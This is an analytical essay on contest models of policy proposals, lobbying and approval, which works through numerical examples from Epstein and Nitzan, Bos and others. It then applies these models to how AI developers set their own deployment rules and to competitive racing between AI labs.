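To prove the theorem, Epstein and Nitzan state that at the politician's chosen policy, both groups' expected payoffs fall as the proposal becomes more extreme. They infer this because each group's payoff peaks at its own preferred proposal. But the challenger's payoff falls only if the proposal is already more extreme than the one the challenger prefers, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove.

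Another difficulty is that Epstein and Nitzan define what the defender gets from winning as the loss it avoids. A more alarming proposal can therefore make the defender better off by this measure, because there is more to avoid. In the price example, the consumers' expected payoff rises from about 0.096 at a proposed price of 0.371 to 0.161 at 0.575. A politician who cared only about welfare measured this way would push the proposed price towards 1, where nobody buys anything, and count the consumers' relief at defeating it as a benefit.

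The definition causes no error when the proposal is already fixed, because it then adds the same amount to every option, but it gives wrong answers when the politician is choosing between proposals.

Measuring both groups' payoffs from the status quo solves the problem. Consumers then start at zero, and they lose if the proposal passes or if they have to spend money to stop it. The challenger's payoff peaks at the proposal it would make itself, so a slightly more extreme proposal barely lowers that payoff. The politician therefore only has to compare the extra outlays with the defender's extra loss. If the outlays grow and carry enough weight, the politician goes further than the challenger would. The conclusion still holds, and its condition is easier to check.

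### How much must the politician care about outlays?

With payoffs measured from the status quo, the politician's objective in the price example simplifies to

(1 − 2*a*) × (total outlays) − *a* × (chance of approval) × p²/2.

The last term, p²/2, is the amount by which the consumers' loss exceeds the firm's profit. The politician wants a bigger fight but dislikes the waste that a high price causes. These are the prices that maximise the objective, again by calculation:

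| Weight on welfare (*a*) | Price the politician proposes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0, which leaves the status quo in place |
| 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.575 |

The proposal exceeds the 0.371 that the firm would have requested once *a* falls below about 0.37, and it exceeds the firm's ideal of 0.5 once *a* falls below 0.25. The second threshold is demanding because the politician must value a dollar of lobbying outlays more than three times as much as a dollar of benefit to the groups.

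When the weight is exactly 0.25, the politician's objective is proportional to the firm's profit. The politician therefore behaves as if working for the firm, even though the politician has no interest in the firm in the model. An observer who saw only the proposal couldn't tell whether the firm had captured the politician or the politician profited from the conflict.

Weights between 0.25 and 0.37 produce a proposal above the firm's restrained request but below its ideal. Epstein and Nitzan offer migration policy as a possible illustration, along with minimum wages and limits on bank branches, but don't test it against data. A government might set a migration quota higher than employers would request if they expected opposition, but lower than they would choose if nobody could object.

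In the row for *a* = 0.4, the politician proposes 0.31. By the theorem's standard this isn't extreme, because the firm would have asked for more. But a politician who cared only about welfare would have left the price at 0, so lobbying revenue is the only reason this politician proposes any increase. Comparing the proposal with the firm's wishes doesn't show that effect. For someone worried about distorted rules, the change from 0 to 0.31 probably matters more than whether the proposal later passes 0.371 or 0.5.

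### When the higher spender always wins

The smaller spender has a chance of winning in the lottery contest, but in an all-pay auction, the other standard model, the higher spender always wins. Both sides still lose what they spend. A rival that could predict a group's spending could beat it by a dollar, so each group varies its spending at random, and the model uses averages.

Epstein and Nitzan say that a more extreme proposal increases total outlays in this kind of contest. Their own price example contradicts them over part of its range. The formula for average total outlays in *The Politics of Randomness* is

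smaller stake × (smaller stake + larger stake) ÷ (2 × larger stake).

The firm always has the smaller stake in this contest. Calculated outlays peak at 0.212, at a price of about 0.44, and fall to 0.208 at the firm's ideal price of 0.5. A politician would never choose a price above 0.5, however much they cared about outlays.

This happens because a higher price discourages the firm. As the price rises, the consumers' stake exceeds the firm's by more. The firm knows that consumers are willing to outbid it, so it more often spends nothing, and consumers can beat it by spending less. In a lottery contest, the weaker side can keep some chance of winning by spending a modest amount, so it is less likely to give up.

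The same reversal also occurs outside the price example. Once a proposal reaches the challenger's ideal, the challenger's stake stops growing while the defender's continues to grow. A more extreme proposal therefore widens the gap between the two stakes and lowers outlays if the challenger has the smaller stake, but narrows the gap and raises outlays if the challenger has the larger one. In an all-pay auction, then, a politician who wants outlays has a reason to exceed the challenger's ideal only when the challenger has more at stake than the defender.

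The politician's proposal can be more extreme than what the groups themselves would propose. Münster studied an all-pay auction in which each group drafts its own proposal. Both groups propose the policy that gives them the largest combined benefit, and since they agree, neither spends anything. In the price example that policy is a price of 0, because any increase costs consumers more than it earns the firm. The politician's price of 0.44 is below the firm's ideal but far above 0. Epstein and Nitzan similarly say that a politician who wants the groups to spend in this setting has to propose something more extreme than they would.

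Which contest a politician would prefer depends on the politician's aims, the stakes and who writes the proposals. Epstein and Nitzan conclude that, for given stakes, a politician who weighs welfare against outlays would always prefer an all-pay auction to a simple lottery. Their formulas imply, however, that the auction raises more money only if the smaller stake is more than about 41% of the larger, so a politician who cared only about outlays would sometimes choose the lottery. The price example meets that condition at the prices that matter here, and outlays peak at 0.212 in the auction compared with 0.153 in the lottery. Münster finds that an all-pay auction brings in nothing when the groups write the proposals, so a politician who wants outlays should then avoid it. *Lotteries vs. All-Pay Auctions in Fair and Biased Contests* (Epstein, Mealem and Nitzan, 2012) shows that if the designer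 can adjust how strongly the odds respond to spending, a fair lottery always raises more than an all-pay auction for a fixed prize. A politician with that much control would therefore have a reason to keep some luck in the decision. Real rule-makers rarely choose their procedures so freely, and Epstein and Nitzan suggest that political culture may rule some contests out.

### Orders and permissions

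The overshoot beyond 0.5 also depends on the assumption that the firm charges exactly the price the politician approves, here 0.575. Epstein and Nitzan argue that the challenger will willingly carry out an approved proposal because, once the contest is over, it prefers the result to the milder policy it would have requested. That comparison holds in the example, where the firm earns 0.244 at a price of 0.575 and 0.233 at the milder price of 0.371.

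But the firm would earn 0.25 by charging 0.5, so if approval only sets a ceiling, it will charge 0.5 even when allowed to charge more. Consumers who foresee this have no more reason to fight a ceiling of 0.575 than one of 0.5. Lobbying outlays therefore stop rising, and the politician has no reason to go further. A minimum wage works differently because employers have to pay it even if the union would have preferred a lower one, for example because some of its members would lose their jobs at a very high wage.

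With a price ceiling, the politician can still exceed the firm's restrained request, because the firm would charge the maximum allowed under any ceiling up to 0.5. Whether a rule compels or merely permits a price therefore matters only for the more surprising result, in which the politician goes beyond the challenger's ideal.

The timing of the lobbying may also matter. In the model, groups lobby only over the approval, so the politician drafts the proposal without pressure. Epstein and Nitzan concede that real groups may also lobby over the draft, and say that their main insight survives as long as the outcome remains uncertain. They don't derive this, and it could fail in some cases. If the groups could pay the politician at the drafting stage, the firm would pay for a price nearer to 0.371, where its expected gain is highest, and consumers would pay for an even lower one. Near 0.575, where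 outlays barely change with the price, even a small payment from either side would lower the proposed price.

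## What changes when one party proposes and another approves?

A politician who benefits from lobbying has little reason to avoid a lobbying fight, because other people pay for it. An interest group that drafts its own proposal has to pay for its own lobbying, and it suffers if its opponents lobby harder. So a drafter who needs someone else's approval may ask for less than one who can also approve the proposal. How much less depends on who pays for the lobbying, what happens if the approver says no, and how much the approver knows about the proposal.

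### Why a drafter who pays for the fight asks for less

Epstein and Nitzan (2000), in *Strategic Restraint in Contests*, study two groups that each choose a proposal and then lobby for it. Purely out of self-interest, each group moves its proposal some way from its ideal policy towards the other group's.

Their numerical example is abstract, but it fits a pollution standard. Suppose the policy, *I*, is the share of its emissions that an industry has to remove. The industry defends the current standard and would prefer a share of 0.05. The challenger, an environmental group, would prefer 0.5. The benefit is *I*(1 − *I*) for the environmental group and *I*(1 − 10*I*) for the industry, so the industry's losses grow quickly as the standard tightens.

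If both sides insist on their ideals, the industry has ten times as much at stake as the environmental group, and the group wins only 9% of the time. Now suppose the group asks for 0.49 instead of 0.5. Its own stake falls by 0.05%, because a small move away from its ideal policy makes little difference to it. The industry's stake falls by 4.4%, because the group's proposal is far from the industry's ideal, and at that distance every step matters. The group therefore faces a weaker opponent after giving up almost nothing. It gains by conceding more until, with the next step, it would lose as much from the policy change as it would gain from weaker opposition.

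The industry makes the same calculation from the opposite side. Epstein and Nitzan report the proposals and stakes below. The last two rows follow from their formulas for the lottery contest.

| | Both sides propose their ideals | Both sides anticipate the fight |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental group's proposal | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| Industry's proposal | 0.05 | 0.083 |
| Environmental group's stake | 0.203 | 0.063 |
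| Industry's stake | 2.025 | 0.125 |
| Total lobbying outlays | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Chance that the environmental group wins | 9% | 33% |

Restraint cuts total outlays by more than three quarters, but it doesn't end the lobbying. If both sides proposed the same standard, either could shift its proposal slightly towards its own ideal and create a small prize worth lobbying for. A side always gains by doing this, because even a modest outlay gives it some chance of winning a lottery contest. Both sides would be better off agreeing on any standard between about 0.09 and 0.14 (Epstein and Nitzan put the upper end at 0.13), but neither would keep to the agreement.

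The remaining gap closes when the higher spender always wins. Münster found that both groups then make the same proposal and spend nothing. A group's expected gain in such a contest is the amount by which its stake exceeds its rival's, and the group with the smaller stake gains nothing. A group can widen that margin by making its proposal better for itself or less harmful to its rival, and both count equally. It therefore does best to propose the policy with the largest combined benefit, which in the pollution example is a standard of 0.091. Under that standard, the industry does much better than in the lottery contest, and the environmental group does very slightly worse.

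These results require both groups to commit to their proposals. If the environmental group could go back to demanding 0.5 once the industry had cut its lobbying budget, the industry wouldn't cut it. Restraint also protects only people who have the means to oppose a proposal, so a proposal both groups agree on can still be extreme by the public's standard.

### Education bills in three American states

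A government that needs a legislature's approval should show the same restraint if winning that approval takes effort. *Strategic compromise, policy bundling and interest group power* (Bellani, Fabella and Scervini, 2023) models a government that proposes a school reform, a legislature that accepts or rejects it, and a teachers' union that lobbies against it. The government has to put effort into persuading legislators, so it bears part of the burden of the lobbying contest.

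Reforms in this model have two parts. Access reforms, such as new schools or scholarships, tend to please unions because they bring jobs and better buildings. Quality reforms, such as performance evaluations or pay linked to results, tend to displease them. The model predicts that a government facing a union will ask for less quality reform and more access reform than it wants. A government that cared only about evaluating teachers might add money for classrooms to reduce the union's opposition.

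Bellani and colleagues looked for this pattern in education bills from 2008 to 2013 in California and Illinois, which had some of the country's strongest teachers' unions, and Texas, which had some of the weakest. They collected successive drafts of each bill, used automated text analysis to identify access and quality reforms, and measured the strength of teachers and their unions in the district of the bill's author. Where opposition was stronger, bills contained fewer quality reforms, but bundling in access reforms counteracted the effect.

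That fits the model, but legislators whose voters include many teachers may simply want fewer quality reforms, rather than holding back ones they want. Legislatures also had to approve the bills in all three states, so we can't tell from the data what governments would have proposed if they could have approved their own reforms. The study is better evidence that drafters respond to organised opponents than that separating the roles makes them do so. The milder bills were also not necessarily better for pupils, who don't have a lobby in the model.

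### An approver who can only say yes or no

So far the approver has had no opinion of its own, and lobbying alone has decided the outcome. Even an approver that judges proposals on their merits can end up with a poor policy in the agenda-setter model, which Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978. *Interest Group Influence on Policy Proposals and Passage* (Bos, 2025) and *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) both build on this model.

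In this model, the approver accepts any proposal it considers at least as good as the status quo. The drafter knows this, so it proposes the policy it likes best among those that would pass.

As an invented example, suppose a school board needs voters to approve its budget. The voters want to spend $10 million and the board wants to spend $20 million. If the voters reject the proposal, the budget falls to $6 million, $4 million below what they want. They dislike overspending and underspending equally, so they will accept up to $14 million, and the board proposes that amount. The table shows how the result changes with the budget that applies after a rejection.

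| Budget if voters reject the proposal | Budget the board proposes, and voters accept |
|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million |
| $8 million | $12 million |
| $6 million | $14 million |
| $2 million | $18 million |
| $0 | $20 million |

If the board could approve its own budget, it would spend $20 million whatever the fallback. Requiring a vote lowers spending to $14 million when the fallback is $6 million, a saving of $6 million, but saves nothing when a rejection would close the schools. Even with the $14 million budget, the voters are no better off than if they had rejected it, and the board gets the whole benefit of the agreement. The power to approve a proposal therefore protects the approver's interests only as well as the fallback does.

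A drafter can ask for more when a rejection would hurt the approver, but strategic restraint leads it to ask for less when opponents can make a fight expensive. Both effects can occur at once. A board facing an angry taxpayers' group might propose less than $14 million to avoid a costly campaign, even though voters would accept $14 million.

An approver who could amend the proposal would change it to $10 million. Being able to write a rival proposal also helps, even if it takes a lot of effort. If drafting their own budget were as much trouble for the voters as living with one that was $2 million too high, they would refuse anything above $12 million. The board would then have to offer $12 million, so the voters would benefit from being able to draft a budget even if they never did.

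Competition between drafters may have a similar effect. *Competitive Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2015) models rival factions that work to improve the quality of their proposals to win over a decision-maker. A faction without rivals could use a well-made proposal to get a policy closer to its own views. Competition weakens that power and leads to policies that suit the decision-maker better. The benefit is greatest when the factions disagree strongly, because they then work harder on their proposals.

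### When a legislator adopts an interest group's draft

Bos combines the two forces in a model where a legislator can adopt a draft from a friendly interest group or write her own at some cost. The friendly group and an opposing group then fight over whether the bill passes, and the higher spender wins. The legislator cares about the policy but doesn't pay for the fight.

Policies lie on a line from −1 to 1. In Bos's numerical example, the status quo is −0.5, the legislator's ideal is 0, the friendly group's is 1 and the opposing group's is −1. The friendly group therefore wants a much bigger change than the legislator does. The table shows results calculated from Bos's formulas, with his legislator's drafting cost of 0.05. It compares a strong ally, whose lobbying costs half as much as the opponent's, with a weak ally, whose lobbying costs twice as much.

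| | Strong ally | Weak ally |
|---|---|---|
| What the legislator would draft herself | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Chance that her draft passes | 85% | 48% |
| What the ally would most like to propose | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| The ally's draft that she adopts | 0.22 | −0.33 |
| Chance that the adopted draft passes | 81% | 59% |

Using a strong ally's draft makes the bill more extreme, because the ally can ask for more than the legislator wants and rely on her reluctance to write her own. The ally would like 0.33 but settles for 0.22, because the legislator would rather do the work of drafting than accept anything higher.

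With a weak ally, the interest group's draft is milder than the legislator's own. It moves policy by 0.17 from the status quo, compared with 0.37 for hers, even though the group's ideal policy is far more extreme. The group's draft is milder because the group, unlike the legislator, has to pay for the campaign. She adopts it because it saves her work and is more likely to pass.

An observer couldn't tell which case applied just from knowing that lobbyists had written a bill and that it had passed. Bos cites research by Mary Kroeger, who found that bills sponsored by interest groups in California were more likely to become law than other bills. One explanation is that the groups write better bills. Another, from Bos's model, is that they avoid sponsoring bills when they expect strong opposition, and leave the difficult ones to legislators.

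Bos also adds an approver who can block the bill before the groups start to fight. Whether this helps depends on what the approver wants. Suppose the strong ally's draft is at 0.22 and the status quo is at −0.5. An approver whose ideal is −0.1 changes nothing, because she still prefers the draft to the status quo. An approver whose ideal is −0.3 would block that draft but accept one at −0.1, so the drafters would moderate their proposal. An approver whose ideal is −0.5 or lower would block every change. An approver therefore improves a bill only if she is fairly content with the status quo but still open to some change. Adding a second approver with similar views may make very little difference.

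### When the approver cannot check the proposal

Unlike the voters in the school example, many approvers don't know exactly what they are deciding on. An approver who knows less than the drafter may turn down good proposals as well as accept bad ones. Ali and colleagues call this the cherry-picking trap.

In the main example, the drafter privately sees eight workable policies and proposes one. A policy is worth *x* to the drafter and 2 − *x* to the approver, who gets 0 if she rejects it. Both gain if *x* is below 2, but only the drafter gains if it is above 2. The value of *x* is random and averages 1, and about 86% of policies benefit both sides. A policy picked at random would be worth 1 to the approver on average, so she would accept it.

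The drafter chooses which policy to propose, and would always offer the one with the highest *x* if the approver could never evaluate proposals. With three policies to choose from, that highest value averages 1.83, so the approver still gains on average by accepting. A fourth policy raises that average to 2.08, and she then does better to reject every proposal.

Ali and colleagues then suppose that the approver can evaluate the proposal one time in four, and that the drafter doesn't know when. If she accepted every proposal she couldn't evaluate, the drafter would try a harmful one whenever it was worth at least a third more to him than the best policy that also suited her. This would happen often enough that accepting those proposals would be a mistake. If she rejected every proposal she couldn't evaluate, harmful ones would never pass, so the drafter would have no reason to try them, and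 it would then be safe for her to accept his proposals without evaluating them.

Neither policy can last, so the approver accepts 17% of the proposals that she can't evaluate. At that rate, the drafter should risk a harmful proposal only if it would bring him almost three times as much as the best shared option. As a result, 84% of proposals would benefit both sides, but only 34% pass.

The drafter also suffers, with an expected payoff of 0.58 to the approver's 0.10. If he could commit to proposing a policy that benefits both whenever one exists, he would get 1.47 and the approver 0.53. If he let chance select one of the eight policies, he would get 0.90 and the approver 1.03. As the number of policies grows, the share of proposals that are good approaches 100%, but the share that passes falls towards 25%, the proportion that the approver can evaluate.

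One remedy is to make the approver better at evaluating proposals. With the example's figures, both sides gain from this until she can evaluate about two thirds of them. Up to that point, the drafter proposes harmful policies as often as before, but more of the good ones pass. Beyond it, she accepts everything she can't evaluate, so further improvement benefits her but leaves the drafter worse off. A drafter facing a poorly informed approver therefore has a selfish reason to help educate her, which is more hopeful than the usual worry that an expert will try to keep its overseer ignorant.

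Requiring the drafter to submit two options has more mixed effects. It helps when he has only a few policies to choose from, because his second-best option is usually less harmful to the approver than his favourite. When he has eight or more, she rejects every pair that she can't evaluate, and the approval rate falls from about a third to about a quarter. Ali and colleagues examine cases with two to ten policies, and she is still better off with two options in all of them. The drafter gains only when he has four to seven policies.

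A third remedy is to involve the approver earlier, which gives her information. Ali and colleagues suggest that the US Senate might have been less suspicious of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 if President Woodrow Wilson had included senators in designing it. Involving lobby groups in the same way wouldn't necessarily work, and if they disagree it may only weaken the policy. *Having Everyone in the Boat May Sink it* (Boerner, 2005) describes interest groups with strong and conflicting views that help to write a policy and end up with a compromise none of them values much. They may then resist putting it into practice more than if the government had chosen the policy alone.

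The cherry-picking model assumes that an approver who can't evaluate a proposal learns nothing about it, and that the two sides meet only once. In practice, an approver can usually read a summary or ask a colleague, and a drafter who expects to return next year has a reputation to protect. Both would probably make the trap less severe. But the model shows a drawback of separating the roles that the contest models leave out, because a party that approves its own proposals would never reject a good one for lack of information.

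### Is a separate approver enough?

The overshoot that Epstein and Nitzan found can occur even when one person drafts a proposal and another approves it. In their model, approval is only a formula that turns the groups' spending into a chance of success. Boerner notes that in one version of their work a bureaucrat makes the proposal and an elected politician approves it. If lobbying sways a new approver in the same way and benefits the drafter as much as before, the drafter will choose the same proposal.

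Separation does help if it takes the benefits of lobbying away from the drafter. In the previous section's price-setting example, the politician who gave welfare a weight of 0.25 proposed 0.50, the firm's ideal price. If a separate approver received half the benefits of lobbying, and the drafter didn't care about that half, the drafter's proposal works out to 0.31, which is less than the firm itself would have requested. If the drafter received a third of the benefits or less, it would leave the price at zero.

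The approver would then profit from the fight. It couldn't change the draft, but it would have a reason to keep its decision open and to welcome alarming proposals. If it also controlled the drafter's budget or career, it could reward such proposals and so restore the drafter's old incentive. The benefits therefore have to be divided between the two offices in practice, and neither office should be able to compensate the other for what it lost.

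An approver whom lobbying can't sway would be better. The groups would have no reason to spend money, so nobody could profit by provoking a fight between them. In the price example, such an approver would reject every increase, because consumers always lose more than the firm gains. The drafter, like the school board, would then look for the proposal it likes best among those the approver will accept. This could still go badly if the status quo were poor or the approver knew too little.

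The approver's attitude to lobbying also matters when the outcome is a compromise. *Contested Compromise* (2026) models reforms that regulators put only partly into force, with the share depending on how hard each side lobbies. Proposed and final reforms are both smaller when regulators consider lobbying harmful and larger when they welcome it. Groups that bear the costs of a reform always do better under regulators who dislike lobbying, while groups that benefit from the reform can do better under regulators who like lobbying. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that partial compromise doesn't remove the incentive to propose too much.

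Ending the proposer's profit from lobbying may not be enough to prevent extreme proposals. Epstein and Nitzan's politician cares about policy only for its effect on the two groups, so without a taste for lobbying he has no reason to propose too much. Bos's legislator has policy views of her own and receives nothing from the lobbyists. Yet with a weak ally she would draft a bigger change than the group that wants change most would, because somebody else pays to defend her bill. To be as cautious as her ally, she would have to bear some of that cost herself, as the governments in Bellani and colleagues' model do when they have to win over the legislature.

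## Do the contest models describe an AI developer ruling on its own models?

The politician in Epstein and Nitzan's price example owns no share in the monopoly. An AI developer has its own product to release, so it is more like the monopoly than the politician, except that it approves its own rules, as if the monopoly could set its own price. The contest models' predictions for the developer depend on who can oppose it and who gains from the opposition.

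### Matching the parts

Suppose a developer is considering a change to its deployment rules that would let it release models with fewer safeguards. The parts of the model then correspond roughly to these:

| Part of the model | In an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Policy | How much the rule permits, such as how capable a model can be before it needs extra safeguards |
| Status quo | The rule now in force or, for a single release, keeping the model unreleased |
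| Challenger | Product teams, investors and customers who want the release |
| Defender | Safety staff, outside critics and anyone who speaks for the people at risk |
| Approver | The company's leadership, sometimes with the board's consent |
| Outlays | Whatever either side gives up to sway the decision |

When the proposal is to tighten a rule, safety staff become the challenger and the product side defends the status quo.

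Outlays are the hardest part of the models to match to an AI developer, because product managers don't make campaign contributions to their chief executive. They can offer staff, computing power or support in some other dispute. Safety staff can offer to shorten a test, or threaten to resign. Langtry (2024), in *Inside the West Wing*, uses a similarly broad idea of what a decision-maker can gain, with the Obama administration's health reform as the main example. The drug industry's association was willing to spend $150 million on adverts supporting the reform, and leaked emails show that officials helped to direct them. In return, the administration dropped a provision that would have allowed imports of cheaper medicines. Control over the adverts was valuable enough to the administration that no money had to reach a politician.

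### A developer that decides alone

If nobody can effectively oppose a developer, it chooses the rule it likes best. Nothing moderates that rule, but it is no more extreme than the developer wants. In the price example, a firm with this power would charge its ideal price of 0.5. It would not lower the price to 0.371 to avoid a fight or raise it to 0.575 to provoke one.

This is probably the closest match to an ordinary release decision at Anthropic or OpenAI, where executives hear advice and then decide. Their preferred rule needn't be reckless, because a company loses money and customers when its model causes harm, and its leaders may care about safety for its own sake. But the company has less reason to count harm to people outside it. Suppose that waiting a month would cost a developer $100 million and prevent $400 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear $50 million.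 Even without any lobbying or bad faith, the developer would gain by releasing now, while someone who counted everyone's losses would wait.

### A developer that needs outside approval

A developer that had to campaign for a government licence against organised opposition would have the same reason for restraint as the firm in the price example.

The contest models are a poorer fit when consent comes from a company's own board or trust. Anthropic's trustees, for instance, would presumably judge a Risk Report on its merits instead of responding to whichever side lobbied harder. The executives would then have to work out what the trustees would accept, as the school board did with its voters. The outcome would depend more on the trustees' knowledge of the AI model than on anyone's spending.

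### Leaders who gain from the fight

The overshoot in Epstein and Nitzan's theorem arises only if leaders benefit when others compete for their favour. For example, a chief executive might leave a release date open while the product team offers engineers for a project the executive favours and the safety team offers to finish its tests sooner. The executive gains from both offers, and might get better ones by proposing a more contentious release.

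Leaders who want the release as much as the product team does would gain little from this. In the price example, if they count the firm's profit as their own and also collect everything both sides spend on lobbying, they get 0.25 by approving the firm's ideal price. Under the formulas, they get at most 0.19 by opening a contest instead, because the proposal may fail. In the lottery contest, outright approval is better for such leaders whatever the stakes. To prefer a contest in this example, they would have to value a dollar of lobbying at about $1.40 of profit or more. Overshoot is therefore more likely from a leader who wants the release somewhat less than the product team does, and who might look like a more neutral judge.

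The company also pays for much of any internal fight. If twenty employees spend a month writing memos for and against a release, it loses twenty months of their work. A politician loses no such work when a union and an employers' association lobby against each other and their efforts cancel out. Internal lobbying can still benefit the company if it produces better tests or arguments. It can also benefit a leader personally at the company's expense, for instance by making both teams more loyal to the leader.

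Langtry's model suggests that leaders may do better by settling fights than by provoking them. In the model, a government faces many interest groups, each concerned with a different law. If the government can't make deals, it spreads its political capital across all the laws. With a quarter of the capital it would need to be certain of winning every fight, it wins each one half the time. If it can make deals, it concedes some laws in return for contributions, which it uses to win all the rest. A chief executive might similarly give the safety team stricter monitoring in exchange for its support on a release. The two sides would then have little open conflict, and the chief executive would have no reason to make the proposal more alarming.

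It isn't known whether leaders at any AI developer gain from conflict in this way, and the evidence would have to come from inside a company. The most direct evidence would be messages that tie a team's concession to a leader's decision, like the emails in the health reform case. It would also help to know whether leaders kept a decision open after the test results were in, and whether their draft went further than the product team wanted. A team's written request isn't enough to show what it wanted, because the team may have asked for less to avoid a fight. The procedures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish list who advises and who decides, but they don't record what anyone offered those people.

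### How well do the other assumptions hold?

In the contest models, approval is uncertain and lobbying changes the odds, so these models fit vague rules better than precise ones. Nobody knows in advance whether a new AI model will pass its tests, but that uncertainty comes from the AI model, not from the teams' efforts. A rule with a fixed test and a fixed passing score gives the teams little to influence. OpenAI's "holistic judgment" gives them more, because each side can hope to influence how the leaders weigh the evidence.

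Both groups in Epstein and Nitzan's model are also already organised. A company organises both its product teams and its safety staff, but the leaders who approve the rule also set the safety staff's budget and can reassign them, so safety staff may fight less hard than their concern warrants. The people outside the company who would bear the harm are the least organised. They may not know that an unreleased model exists, and no company procedure includes them.

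In the price example, if only a tenth of the consumers could lobby, the firm's best request would rise from 0.371 to about 0.46, and it would win about 87% of the time instead of 44%. A separate approver would then do little to moderate the firm. A politician who cared only about outlays would go further, to about 0.73, to alarm the few consumers who could lobby, even though they and the firm would together spend only a quarter as much as before.

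The models also require the stakes to grow as the proposal becomes more extreme. This is plausible when a deployment rule is loosened moderately, because the product team gains freedom and safety staff have more to worry about. But like a price ceiling, such a rule sets a limit; it permits a release without requiring one. Leaders who benefit from conflict could therefore propose a looser rule than the product team cautiously requests, but they would have little reason to propose one looser than the team's ideal unless opponents expected the company to use the extra room later. The product team's stake may also stop growing sooner than its opponents expect, because a serious incident harms the company too, as the Hugging Face break-in harmed OpenAI.

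### Models built for self-regulation

Economists who study self-regulation can explain why rules are lax even when nobody profits from a lobbying fight. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models an organisation that polices its own members, as the New York Stock Exchange does. A customer hires a member to make an investment but can't see how it turned out, so the member could falsely report a poor result and keep the difference. Customers can keep members honest by relying on investigations and fines, or by paying a generous fee whenever a member reports success. If the organisation rarely investigates, customers have to pay the fee and members earn more, so the organisation investigates less often than customers would choose.

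DeMarzo and colleagues then add a government that can also investigate. The organisation responds with just enough policing to keep the government from doing so. In the main example of this in Van Koten and Ortmann's *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2014), an unsupervised organisation would investigate 32% of reports of a poor result and earn 17. Under government oversight, the same rate would earn it only 10, because the government would add its own investigations. By investigating 67%, more than twice as many, the organisation avoids any government investigations and earns 11.

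Van Koten and Ortmann tested the prediction in a laboratory with 168 participants, who played the organisation or the government over ten rounds. By the last rounds, 50% to 60% of pairs made the predicted choices, compared with the 11% expected from random choice. Most errors came from participants playing the organisation, who had to foresee the government's response. Because all participants could see the payoffs in advance, the experiment tests whether people can find the profitable strategy, but provides little evidence about whether real self-regulators face such payoffs.

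For an AI developer, this model predicts safeguards just strong enough to discourage lawmakers from stepping in. The threat of intervention works only if the government can see how strictly the organisation polices its members, which is harder when a developer also verifies its own compliance. A developer that writes rules for itself also differs from an exchange with many members. Suijs (2019) studies a closer case, in which separate firms may be able to avoid disclosure rules by voluntarily telling investors more. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, find that self-policing can displace the penalties that members would otherwise suffer through lost reputation, and leave customers worse off. Something similar might happen if customers looked less closely at a developer's record because it had a safety framework.

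Grajzl and Murrell (2007), in *Allocating lawmaking powers*, ask when a government should let an industry fill in the details of a law. They assume that an industry can adapt rules more cheaply than a government can, but will use the power to tilt them its own way. In their model, self-regulation is better for society when

σ² ÷ (*p* − *c*)² + ¾α² − ½α > 0.

Here σ² is the variance of the surprises after the law passes, *p* and *c* are the rules that producers and consumers prefer, and α, from 0 to 1, is the weight the government gives to consumers. With equal weights, self-regulation is better only if the typical surprise (σ) is more than a quarter of the distance between the two sides' preferred rules. If they want standards 8 points apart, the typical surprise must exceed 2 points. Once the government gives consumers more than two thirds of the weight, self-regulation is always better,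 because the industry's influence offsets the government's bias.

In this model, the fast pace of change in AI favours self-regulation, but developers and the public may also disagree sharply about acceptable risk, which counts against it. The formula depends on the balance between the two, so uncertainty alone isn't enough to justify leaving the rules to developers. Governments can also choose badly. In Grajzl and Murrell's model, a government allied with producers hands over power too readily, while one that favours consumers holds on to it too long, and the second mistake is more common.

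Their model fits AI developers only loosely. It starts with a law that delegates power to the industry, whereas developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Under either arrangement, the government and producers negotiate the details without the public, and consumers matter only as far as the government cares about them.

Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, model an agency that drafts a rule knowing that the industry will try to weaken it. Suppose the industry wants a strictness of 0 and the agency wants 10. Under their formulas, with one set of invented parameter values, the agency announces 16 and the industry pushes it down to 8. The agency accepts less than 10 because resisting is a burden. If that burden were five times as heavy, the agency would announce 0, and the industry would get everything it wanted without lobbying. Groll and O'Halloran suggest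 defining capture as this last outcome.

Similarly, a developer's head of safety who expects to defend every strict rule against product managers might draft only rules those managers would accept. Outsiders would see no dispute and might conclude that everyone agreed. In the model with the original costs, a legislature that wanted a final strictness of 10 would prefer an agency that wanted 12, because lobbying would bring the result back to 10. A board that expects the product side to push hard might therefore compensate by appointing a safety officer who is somewhat stricter than the board itself.

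### Competition between developers

A limited search found no test of the contest model on AI companies. Little other recent work on AI rules examines developers that write their own. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models an outside regulator and finds that a weak safety rule can make products less safe if it applies only to the specialists who adapt a general AI model. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers voluntary self-regulation and rates it the weakest of four ways to govern AI systems in use, partly because some safeguards need an independent body to vouch for them. That rating is based on its authors' judgement, not on a test of how companies behave.

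More of the recent formal and laboratory work is about racing, the main rival explanation for permissive rules. A developer that fears losing its lead may loosen a rule even if nobody lobbies it and its leaders gain nothing from internal conflict.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative scenario with three labs. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three, but a lab that moves faster has a better chance of winning the market. The labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering. If they race, they take 18 months to develop AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be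 about 4%.

Each racing lab ignores the two thirds of the added danger that falls on its rivals. That and ordinary impatience explain only a small part of the labs' speed. Gan attributes the rest to competition for the market, but chose the strength of that competition to make the labs race at the assumed speed. The 18 months and the 75% also come from another group's scenario. The calculation therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but isn't evidence that real competition is that strong. It does explain why a developer might doubt the value of acting alone, since one lab's restraint reduces the danger much less than a common rule would.

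In the model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can keep to a slower pace because each expects that speeding up would start a race. But they may still end up racing, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

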